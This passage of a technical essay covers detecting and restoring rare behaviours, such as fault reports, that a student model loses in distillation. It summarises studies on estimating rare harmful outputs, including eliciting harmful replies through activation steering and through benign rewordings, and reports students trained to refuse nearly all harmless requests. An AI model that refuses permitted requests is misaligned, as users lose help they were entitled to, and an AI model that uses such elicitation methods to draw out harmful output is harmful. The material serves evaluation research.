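The developer can feed the student reports that the teacher wrote and measure the probability the student assigns to each one, instead of waiting for the student to write a report. This takes one pass through the student per report and works for probabilities far too small to estimate by counting reports in the student's own output.

The probability of one report understates how likely the behaviour is, because it leaves out every other wording. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which missed sentences that gave the same information in a different order. They also tried measuring the probability of a single revealing keyword, but that assumes the model has already written the words before it.

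If the teacher's probabilities are available too, the developer can correct for wording. Let $y_1, \dots, y_k$ be reports that the teacher wrote on tasks $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and let $R_T$ be the teacher's rate. The student's rate is then approximately

$$R_S \approx R_T \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_S(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_T(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

The division compensates for the fact that common wordings appear more often in the sample. Suppose there are only two wordings:

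| Wording | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0008 | 0.00001 | 0.0125 |
| B | 0.0002 | 0.00009 | 0.45 |

Four-fifths of the teacher's reports use wording A, so the average ratio is 0.8 × 0.0125 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.10. Multiplying by the teacher's rate of 0.001 gives 0.0001, which is the student's true rate. Wording A alone would have given 0.0000125, one-eighth of the true rate.

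Most of the work is collecting the reports. Getting 100 of them takes about 100,000 teacher replies to ordinary tasks, or about 500 replies to faulty tasks if the teacher reports a fifth of the faults. The estimate will usually be too low if the student has its own way of reporting that the teacher almost never uses. The test also can't detect the loss of an action that the developer hasn't thought to collect.

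Token probabilities can also show where in a report the student fails. Suppose two students both assign a 40-token report a probability of $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$. The first assigns the opening token a probability of one in a million and each later token 80%, so it can complete a report but almost never begins one. The second assigns every token 57%, so its uncertainty is spread evenly across the report. Only the first student matches the pattern expected when truncated probabilities have removed the opening token from the training signal.

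### Training a discriminator

A discriminator can find a missing action that nobody has named in advance. The developer collects outputs from the teacher and the student on the same tasks, trains the discriminator on some of them to tell which model produced each output, and tests it on the rest.

Suppose the student never reports and otherwise behaves exactly like the teacher. The best possible classifier assigns every report to the teacher and everything else to the student. It is right about all the student's outputs and 0.1% of the teacher's, so its accuracy is

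$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.001) = 50.05\%$$

Distinguishing this from 50% takes about 8 million test outputs at the same significance level and chance of detection as before. A developer who looks only at average accuracy will therefore conclude the two models are identical.

The individual scores are much more informative. An ideal classifier gives a report a 100% probability of coming from the teacher and every other output slightly less than 50%. A sample of 3,000 teacher outputs has a 95% chance of containing at least one report, which will rank at the top when the outputs are sorted by score. The developer can therefore find the missing action by reading the few outputs with the highest scores.

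A classifier needs examples to learn from, and 3,000 teacher outputs contain only about three reports. Getting 50 into the training set would take about 50,000 outputs. If both models' probabilities are available, the developer can skip the classifier and rank the teacher's outputs by $\ln(p_T/p_S)$, which gives the same order as the ideal classifier.

Real students also differ from their teachers in many common choices, and these differences can hide the rare one. Suppose that at each of 200 tokens the teacher is evenly split between two wordings and the student favours one of them 60 to 40. The log-ratio of an ordinary reply then averages 4 nats, but the highest among 3,000 replies is about 14. If the student is 1,000 times less likely than the teacher to begin a report, a typical report scores about 11, and about two dozen ordinary replies score higher. Ranking outputs by their largest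 single-token log-ratio avoids this problem in this example, because the opening of the report scores 6.9 and no ordinary token scores more than 0.22.

Even then, the top of the list may contain harmless habits, such as a greeting that only the teacher uses, so a person has to decide which differences matter.

### Similarity scores for agents

Published measures of agent similarity are broader and assess whether two agents generally work in the same way. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 models on 150 simulated customer-service tasks. Its Action Graph Similarity (AGS) combines three scores, covering which optional tools an agent uses, habits such as checking a record after changing it, and how the agent reuses the results of earlier tool calls. A tool counts as optional on a task if some successful models use it there and others don't.

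Leaving out mandatory tools matters because every successful agent has to use them. Including them raised the tool score by an average of 12.2 percentage points for models that didn't come from the reference model's company. Measures that compare texts can be even less sensitive. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, was between 0.889 and 0.951 for all 18 models.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured how similar it had become to its teacher and to DeepSeek-R1, which had no part in the training. They also used graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one agent's graph of tool calls into another's, and converted it into a similarity score.

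| Measure | Change in similarity to the teacher | Change in similarity to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AGS | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Graph edit similarity | +0.23 | +0.20 |

The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 shows that most of the gain was not specific to the teacher, perhaps because the student had become better at the tasks. The second measure alone would have suggested that the student had copied its teacher closely. This is one training run, but it shows why a similarity test needs a second model as a control.

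None of these scores is suited to finding a missing rare action. An action that occurs in one task out of 1,000 has only a 14% chance of appearing in 150 tasks. Even if it appeared once, missing it would affect only one task's contribution to the average, so a student could lose the action completely and still score high. Separating optional from mandatory behaviour is still useful, because a developer can then count how often a student uses a rare optional tool instead of averaging it with the others.

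### Importance sampling over outputs

When a student reports too seldom to count, the developer can sample from another model that reports more often and correct for the difference. This method is importance sampling, and the model that writes the samples is the proposal. With $q$ for the proposal's probabilities and $h(y)$ equal to one if $y$ contains a report and zero otherwise, the estimate for a task $x$ is

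$$\hat{R}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_S(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

The formula for scoring the teacher's reports is the special case in which the teacher is the proposal. Suppose the student reports in one in a million of its replies to a task, and a proposal reports in 20% of its replies. Out of 500 replies from the proposal, about 100 contain a report. If these reports all had the same weight $p_S/q$, the estimate would have a relative standard error of 9%. Direct sampling would need about 125 million replies for the same precision.

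The weights vary, so the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of proposal. The proposal must be able to produce every report the student could produce. If it rarely produces the student's most likely reports, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. A developer should check whether one or two replies account for most of the total.

Angell and colleagues built their proposals by activation steering. They took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples, and added a multiple of it to the activations as the model wrote. To keep each proposal close to the original model, they mixed the steered and original models' token probabilities or switched back to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

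With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. But the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 direct samples, so it provides little evidence about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

The same study shows that a result can depend heavily on how the task is worded. The researchers had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% under the rewording that raised it most. The developer in the office example should therefore estimate the student's rate on several wordings of each task.

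Importance sampling requires the student's probabilities, and steering requires access to its activations. The developer also needs a detector for reports. A copy of the student fine-tuned on a few reports could serve as the proposal distribution for importance sampling, as long as its reports still varied in wording.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach rare outputs gradually, without building a second model. They start with one reply, cut it off at a random point and have the same model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring replies that score higher on the property of interest. Repeating this while strengthening the preference produces increasingly unusual replies. A final calculation corrects the estimated probabilities for this preference.

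The researchers tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Some of the lowest estimates changed by almost their full value when the number of steps was doubled, so the researchers treat these estimates as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

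The method works best when the score rises smoothly towards the rare event. A reading difficulty score does this, but a score for the presence of a report is either zero or one, so it can't guide the search. A developer would need a substitute score, such as the highest probability the student gives to the opening of a report at any point in its reply.

### Rare inputs and activation extrapolation

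Under greedy decoding, we estimate the share of tasks that prompt a report by randomly sampling inputs rather than outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares four methods for this problem, using models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimates how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's top choice.

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to inputs. One calculates, separately for each position, which input tokens tend to raise the chosen token's score, and makes those tokens more common. The other changes the input one token at a time and favours changes that raise the score, so it can also find tokens that work only in combination. Both then weight each successful input by its probability under the original distribution.

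The other two use activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find any input that produces the chosen token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's final internal activation on $n$ ordinary inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial activations (4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs), and counts how many would give the chosen token the highest score. A simpler baseline fits a normal distribution to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score, and uses it to estimate how often the gap would close.

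Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. The researchers compared the estimates with results from running the model on 4.3 billion random inputs, for tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling did best on average, followed by QLD. The baseline was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The importance-sampling method that treats positions separately did better on smaller models, while the one that searches for combinations did better on larger ones.

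Importance sampling fails if the search finds no successful input. The paper gives the extreme case of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but estimating how often the code appears is easy by treating the output as random. Activation extrapolation could help in such cases if its assumption about how the activations vary is correct.

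A developer could use either approach to estimate how often the student's top choice on a random task is the opening token of a report. But the published tests used sequences of independently drawn tokens instead of real tasks, and a single output token instead of a whole report.

### Zero estimates and the cost of errors

Comparing these methods requires a measure of error that works across many orders of magnitude. The original study used the Itakura–Saito loss. With $p$ for the true probability and $\hat{p}$ for the estimate, it is

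$$D = \frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero, which often happens when a search finds nothing. The researchers therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer estimating an unknown probability can't do.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaces this loss with one that stays finite at zero:

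$$B(p, \hat{p}) = \int_{p}^{\hat{p}} \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents the infinite penalty. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so an estimator can't lower its expected loss by reporting something other than its best estimate. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalises estimates that are too low relative to those that are too high. The table gives the penalties for a tenfold error with $\varepsilon = 0$, rescaled so that they don't depend on how rare the event is.

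| $\alpha$ | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The paper also introduces a staged method. It starts from a large set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, copies them, varies the copies at random and repeats the selection. The estimate is the product of the proportions that survive each stage. If half survive each time, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 30 stages, and each stage only requires sampling a common event.

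On the earlier study's benchmark, the best method depended on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the staged method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, QLD beat the staged method, because QLD tends to overestimate and this setting penalises overestimates lightly. Without the fitted adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

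An overestimate is the safer error for a harmful behaviour, but an underestimate is safer when checking whether a student has lost a useful action, because an overestimate would hide the loss. QLD tends to overestimate, so a developer looking for missing reports should choose a value of $\alpha$ below 1.5.

The staged method draws activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs, and some of these may not correspond to any possible text. The reference values are also uncertain. At a probability of one in a billion, even 4.3 billion random inputs contain only about four successes, which gives a standard error of nearly 50%.

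### Forecasting from the most likely tasks

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the queries most likely to produce a behaviour to those that a larger sample would contain. They measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each query in a test set and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that for the highest scores

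$$\ln(\text{share of queries scoring above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. As a result, $-\ln p$ for the most likely query falls by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the student's probability of reporting is $10^{-6}$ at the top 1% of tasks and $10^{-4}$ at the top 0.1%. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

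| Number of tasks | Student's probability of reporting on the most likely one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

In tests on requests for dangerous information, the researchers used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a standard distribution to all the queries. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

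The method depends on only ten measurements and assumes that future tasks resemble the test set. It also works poorly for actions that depend on a distinct trigger. If the student reports only duplicated columns and no task in the test set has one, the highest scores can't be used to predict what happens when one appears.

For a missing action such as reporting, the forecast only estimates how likely the student is to report in the task that most favours reporting. It doesn't show whether the student reports as often as the teacher, so the developer would have to make the same forecast for the teacher and compare the two.

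### An experiment with planted reports

These tests can show that a student reports too rarely, but the developer often can't tell why without knowing the teacher's true rate or what the student could do before training. An experiment can solve both problems by planting the action at known rates.

The developer needs one version of the teacher that never reports a duplicated column, with probabilities $p_0$, and another that always does, with probabilities $p_1$. The planted teacher is a mixture of the two:

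$$p_T(y \mid x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_0(y \mid x) + \varepsilon\,p_1(y \mid x)$$

For sequence distillation, the developer chooses a version at random for each task and lets it write the whole reply. For logit distillation, the target at each token is a weighted average of the two versions' probabilities. The weights start at $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ and change according to how likely each version was to write the text so far.

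The experiment should cover rare choices and rare situations separately. For a rare choice, every sheet has a duplicated column and the teacher reports a share $\varepsilon$ of them. For a rare situation, only a share $\varepsilon$ of the sheets has one and the version that always reports handles all of those. With 10,000 training transcripts, four planted rates give very different amounts of evidence:

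| Planted rate | Average number of reports in training | Replies without a report needed to show a tenfold loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 300,000 |

At each rate, the developer trains separate students on text, on full probabilities and on the 50 largest probabilities. Each condition needs several students with different random seeds and newly sampled transcripts. At the lowest rate, a dataset may contain no reports, so a single student could succeed or fail by chance. Taking more samples from that student would measure its behaviour more precisely but wouldn't show whether the training method is reliable.

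Three controls help to interpret the results:

- The starting model, before any distillation, shows what the student could already do.
- A student trained on the same tasks, but with ordinary replies in place of all the reports, shows the effect of distillation without the planted action.
- A student trained on equal numbers of reports and ordinary replies shows whether a model of this size can learn the action at all.

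The developer then takes four measurements on new sheets. The first is production, the rate at which the student reports faults at a temperature of 1 and under greedy decoding. The second is likelihood, which the developer estimates from the teacher's reports and corrects for wording. The last two measure recognition. In one, the student chooses between a correct report and one that names the wrong column. In the other, it judges single replies, including some that continue past a fault. Every test should include sheets without faults, to reveal false reports.

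Recovery is how much the production rate rises after brief training on 1, 5 or 20 reports. The control, which had no reports in its earlier training, has to receive the same brief training. If the control learns just as quickly, the planted student's recovery is no evidence that it had retained anything.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The student reports at the teacher's rate and on the right sheets | It has learned the action |
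| The overall rate is right, but reports are as common on sound sheets as on faulty ones | It has learned how often to report but not when |
| Reports appear at a temperature of 1 but not under greedy decoding | Decoding hides an action it has learned |
| Reports are missing, but the likelihood estimate matches the teacher's rate | The detector or the sampling settings are at fault |
| Reports are rare, but likelihood is higher and recovery faster than in the control without reports | It has learned part of the action |
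| Reports are rare and recognition is good, but every measurement matches the control without reports | Its recognition comes from the starting model or from ordinary tasks |
| Reports are rare and recognition is poor, but the student trained on equal numbers succeeds | The training signal was too weak |
| The student trained on equal numbers fails too | It lacks the ability or information to report |

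Comparing students trained on different signals narrows down the cause further. If sampling noise is the cause, students trained on text should improve with more transcripts at the same planted rate, and students trained on full probabilities should need fewer transcripts. If truncation is the cause, more transcripts won't help, but students trained on the 50 largest probabilities should complete a report normally once the developer supplies its first few words.

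## Using recognition to restore missing behaviour

If a student reports too few faults, a developer can show it more examples of fault reports. Alternatively, the developer can let the student write its own replies and have a judge (a person, a program or another model) reward the good reports. The second approach relies on good reports being easier to recognise than to produce, but it works only if the student sometimes writes a good report.

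### Added demonstrations and reweighting

Suppose the teacher reports a fault in one in 1,000 tasks, so 10,000 transcripts contain about ten reports. The developer can run the teacher on sheets with planted faults to collect another 990 reports, or multiply the loss on each of the ten existing reports by 100. Neither method requires anyone to score the student's replies.

Both methods change the rate that the student learns. With $\varepsilon$ for the natural rate and $w$ for the weight on each report, the rate that minimises the loss is

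$$\frac{w\varepsilon}{w\varepsilon + 1 - \varepsilon}$$

Giving each of the ten reports a weight of 100 raises the report rate to 9.1%, about 90 times the teacher's rate. Adding 990 reports instead gives the same rate and shows the student many more wordings, whereas reweighting repeats the same ten. Reweighting has no effect if the transcripts contain no reports.

The higher rate does little harm if the student can tell faulty sheets from sound ones. If it can't, and one task in 200 is faulty, it will write about 900 false reports in 10,000 ordinary tasks. This is similar to the side effect of safety fine-tuning described earlier, where models refused more harmless requests.

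The choice of demonstrations also affects how often the student reports faults. If the teacher reports a fifth of the faults it meets, 500 faulty tasks give 100 reports and 400 replies that carry on without mentioning the fault. Training on all 500 teaches the student to report 20% of faults, while training on only the 100 reports teaches it to report nearly all of them. The developer may prefer that, but the student is then no longer imitating the teacher.

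### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the student writes $n$ replies to a task and the judge picks the one with the highest score. If the student reports with probability $p$, the chance that at least one reply contains a report is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Student's reporting rate | Chance of a report in 16 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 300 |
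| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000016% | 3 billion |

The developer can also train the student on the winning replies and repeat the process. With 16 replies per task, a perfect judge and a student that copies the winners exactly, the behaviour's rate rises from 0.1% to 1.6% after one round, 23% after two and 98% after three. The judge's preference determines the final rate, so the student can end up with a much higher rate than the teacher.

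If reports occur in one in a billion replies, the first round will almost certainly fail. Sixteen replies to each of 10,000 tasks have a 0.016% chance of containing a report, and the judge can only select from those replies.

### Reinforcement learning from a judge

In reinforcement learning, the student writes replies and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Suppose a report earns 1 and any other reply earns 0. The average reward is $p$, the probability that the student reports, and its slope with respect to the student's log-odds of reporting is $p(1-p)$. This slope is 0.25 when the student reports half the time, about 0.001 when it reports once in 1,000 tasks, and practically zero when it reports once in a billion.

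Many methods, including the widely used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compare several replies to the same task and learn from differences in their rewards. If the student reports once in 1,000 tasks, a group of eight replies has a 0.8% chance of containing a report. In the other groups, every reply gets zero reward, so the student learns nothing from them.

Developers usually also penalise the student for moving away from its starting model. With reward $r$, starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy is

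$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Razin and colleagues' proof uses this construction, so the same limit applies. With a reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, even perfect optimisation would raise a rate of one in a billion to only about one in 45,000.

### Why learning a judge first can help

A judge trained on the same examples as the student has no information beyond those examples. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a judge and then using it for reinforcement learning still tends to work better than training the student directly on the examples.

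The researchers study preference data, in which each example pairs a better reply with a worse one. Direct training, which they call offline, adjusts the policy so that its own probabilities rank the pairs correctly. Online training fits a reward model to the pairs and then uses it to score the policy's new replies. They prove that both methods produce the same policy if the optimisation is exact and the reward models can express the same rankings as the policies.

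Their experiments, which trained Pythia models to summarise text, gave a different result. Both routes used the same loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new training pair. GPT-4o preferred the online summaries to the offline ones. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline training, without any new human preferences.

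Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that the reward model is simpler to learn than the policy. In their maze example, a judge only needs to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction in every cell. If training finds simple reward models with less data, reinforcement learning only has to consider the policies that are best for some simple reward model, whereas direct training has to search all policies.

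Two results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of $n$ summaries about as well as one the size of the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online round barely helped, so the extra samples alone don't seem to explain the advantage.

The researchers also tested two tasks in which judging should be no easier than producing:

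- For two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, the online round added about one percentage point to the win rate at most.
- When the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, the online round added nothing. A judge needs to know the reference summary to compute this score, and a policy that knew it could simply write it out.

These tests support the explanation but don't rule out others. Two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement, and a reward model may be bad at learning ROUGE-L. All the experiments are on summarisation, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the five others they considered.

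The account also depends on the policy being able to produce something worth rewarding. With 25 samples per prompt, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies would appear for only about 2.5% of prompts. If a student can already write a good report but seldom starts one, producing the report is hardly more complex than judging it, so added demonstrations may work just as well.

### Adversarial imitation

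When no judge of good reports is available, a discriminator can be used instead. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the learner is rewarded for actions that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's, and training alternates between the two.

Ho and Ermon showed that with an ideal discriminator, this procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the demonstrator's and the learner's situations and actions, apart from a bonus for randomness. Dropping a rare action adds little to this divergence. If the teacher reports once in 1,000 tasks and the student never does, the divergence is 0.00035 nats. If the student favours one of the teacher's two equally common wordings 60 to 40, the divergence is 0.005 nats, about 15 times as much.

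A good discriminator would give a report a very high score, but the learner receives that score only if it writes a report. Because the reward is largest for the actions the learner is least likely to try, adversarial training tends to drop modes. The learner reproduces some of the demonstrator's behaviours well and omits others.

A discriminator can also reward something the learner can't do. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. The discriminator may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The learner then spends its time trying to collect stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways.

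### Mimicry and meeting halfway

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the human should change how they do the task so that the learner can copy them. There are three actors:

- Hugh, a human, demonstrates the task.
- Arthur, an AI system, learns to do it.
- Eva, another AI system, looks at an output and guesses whether Hugh or Arthur produced it.

In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task. Hugh must succeed, but in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's. Arthur has no information about the task's purpose and learns only to make Eva mistake its work for Hugh's. In the block-stacking case, Hugh would stack slowly, because Eva could recognise a quick success as his. Arthur could then copy the slow success.

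Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure. If Arthur keeps failing, Eva can identify its outputs, because Hugh always succeeds. She can then divide all the ways of doing the task into those she attributes to Hugh and those she attributes to Arthur. Training is stuck only if Arthur can't find a successful method among those she attributes to Hugh, and Hugh can't find one among those she attributes to Arthur. If Eva can't learn any division that blocks both of them, Arthur can learn the task.

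Christiano calls this condition success by the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur. It can fail even when each of them can do the task. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can cross a room, but their intersection can't move at all.

Hugh is responsible for finding a method that Arthur can copy. He needs to know which of his behaviours distinguish him from Arthur, so Eva must provide detailed feedback, explain her judgements or use a model that he can inspect. In the video game, he could see that collecting stars identifies him and stop doing it. In harder cases, he might need AI assistants to help him act like Arthur. RAIL's teacher adapted in a similar way automatically, learning to search the corners because its student would have to.

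The definition of the task is critical for rare behaviours. If the task is only to total the column, reporting faults is a habit that identifies Hugh, and the game encourages him to give it up. The developer must therefore define success to include reporting faults. Faulty sheets also need to be common in the game, because Eva would have almost no chance to detect a missing report on ordinary tasks.

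Christiano presents the scheme as a proposal, without experiments. He notes that work on adversarial training shows that Eva's and Arthur's abilities must be kept roughly equal. In the essay on apprenticeship learning, he adds that if Eva trains only against Arthur's latest strategy, the two could cycle through the same strategies. Training against all of Arthur's past strategies avoids this.

### Letting the student choose the situations

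DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, moves the demonstrator's help to the situations in which the student needs it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the student on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the student and repeat.

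When a student has totalled the wrong column, the demonstrator supplies the right action. The student can then learn how to recover from a mistake the demonstrator never makes, without having to come up with the right action itself.

But the student has to reach the situation. If one sheet in 10,000 has a certain fault and the student works through 1,000 sheets, there is a 90% chance that the demonstrator never gets to label that fault. The same problem can arise within a task, if a fault shows only on a second tab that the student never opens. In the original algorithm, the demonstrator can take some of the actions in early rounds, which makes such situations easier to reach.

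On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. In the version that uses the least compute, the teacher scores only the tokens the student samples, giving each a score of $\ln(p_T/p_S)$. If the student never samples the token that opens a report, that token never gets a score.

The teacher can instead supply its probabilities for all possible next tokens. The student then no longer has to choose the opening token, but the direction of the KL becomes crucial. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, compare how strongly each direction raises the score of a token $v$:

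$$\text{forward KL: } p_T(v) - p_S(v) \qquad\quad \text{reverse KL: } p_S(v)\left[\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} + \text{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)\right]$$

Suppose the teacher starts a report on a faulty sheet 20% of the time, and the student does so one time in a million. If the only choices are reporting and carrying on, forward KL pushes the student's score for reporting up by 0.2, about 16,000 times as much as the 0.000012 from reverse KL.

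| Method | Must the student reach the situation? | Must the student take the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Added demonstrations | No | No |
| Best-of-n or reinforcement learning from a judge | Yes | Yes |
| DAgger | Yes, unless the demonstrator takes over | No |
| On-policy distillation, chosen tokens only | Yes | Yes |
| On-policy distillation, all probabilities, reverse KL | Yes | No, but learning is very slow |
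| On-policy distillation, all probabilities, forward KL | Yes | No |

Even with forward KL, the teacher can't score the rest of a report until the student has started one.

### Evidence on the direction of the KL

Strauss and colleagues prove that the time forward KL needs to raise an unlikely token grows only with the logarithm of $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the student's initial probability. For reverse KL, the time grows at least as fast as a power of $1/p_0$ divided by that logarithm. The exponent is one with two tokens but falls to about 0.08 with a realistic vocabulary of 128,000, so this lower bound guarantees little of practical use.

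Their experiment is therefore the better evidence. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model to complete code using Python functions released after that model, with a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher. When the student initially gave the first token of the correct function name a probability of at most 0.001, training with forward KL soon made it name the function as often as the teacher did. Reverse KL was much slower. An equal mixture of the two did about as well as forward KL alone. On tasks where the student was already fairly competent, reverse KL did at least as well as forward KL.

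The same paper identifies another problem with minimising the reverse KL over whole replies instead of token by token. Such training favours openings after which the student and teacher already agree. In effect, it multiplies the teacher's probability for each opening by $e^{-K}$, where $K$ is the reverse KL over the rest of the reply, and rescales the results.

Suppose $K$ is 1 nat after a refusal and 5 nats after a helpful answer. If the teacher refuses 17.5% of the time, the student's target refusal rate is 92%. Strauss and colleagues observed such a shift with a Qwen3-8B teacher that refused 17.5% of harmless requests. Its student came to refuse nearly all of them, whereas token-level training moved the student towards the teacher's rate.

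Short, formulaic reports would become too common, as refusals did, while reports that led to unfamiliar text would become too rare. For example, if the disagreement were 5 nats for reporting and 1 nat for carrying on, a teacher's reporting rate of 20% would become a target of 0.5%.

### High agreement on poor answers

A developer who monitors on-policy distillation by how closely the student's token probabilities match the teacher's can miss a complete failure. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that kept repeating the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." The more it repeated the sentence, the more confidently the teacher predicted another repetition. The two models' most likely tokens soon always matched, and the median KL divergence fell to 0.0004 nats.

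On a fixed set of mathematics problems, the share of replies with such loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards. When Yu and colleagues gave the teacher the beginning of a loop, it continued the loop in 93% of cases. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly warns that the teacher's token probabilities are a poor guide to the quality of a whole answer when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write.

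Agreement between student and teacher can also be uninformative in answers without loops. In *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) had a Qwen3-8B student solve mathematics problems, then compared the probabilities that the student and a Qwen3-32B teacher gave to each token the student wrote. Ma counted a token as agreement if the student's probability was between about 0.6 and 1.8 times the teacher's. Of all the tokens, 68% both showed agreement and belonged to wrong answers.

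That 68% is what we would expect if agreement and wrong answers were unrelated, since 74% of all tokens were in wrong answers and 92% showed agreement. Agreement was a weak sign that an answer was correct. Of the tokens with agreement, 27% came from correct answers, compared with 21% of those without it. On problems that the teacher had solved in all four of its attempts, 15% of tokens combined agreement with a wrong answer, again about the share expected by chance.

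*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely tokens rose steadily in successful training runs and stayed flat in failing ones. Training on the shared tokens alone worked as well as training on all of them.

The choice of models may explain much of the difference. The successful run used a teacher and student that Yu and colleagues also tested as their example of a closely matched pair. On that pair, their method, which concentrates on disagreements, improved accuracy by only one percentage point over standard on-policy distillation. With a poorly matched pair, it raised accuracy from 6.9% to 20.3%. Rising overlap may therefore be a good sign when two models are already similar, as long as the developer also reads the answers.

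Tokens that are likely only under the teacher matter most for restoring missing behaviours. In the poorly matched pair, the student gave such tokens a median probability of 0.0002, so four replies would rarely include them. Yu and colleagues added a forward-KL loss on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at the positions where the student covered them worst. This change alone raised accuracy to 18.3%. It would also help with a report that the teacher starts 20% of the time, because at most five tokens can be that likely and the report's first token would therefore be in the top 16. If the teacher started the report with a probability of only 0.001, that token could easily fall outside the top 16.

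### Sorting problems by eight samples

Since forward KL is better at introducing behaviour and reverse KL at refining it, a developer might choose between them for each problem. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, test this on mathematics. Before training, the teacher and student each answer every problem eight times, and the results determine the treatment:

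| Correct answers in eight attempts | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Student none, teacher at least one | Forward KL |
| Student at least one, teacher more | Reverse KL |
| Teacher no more than student | Skip the problem |

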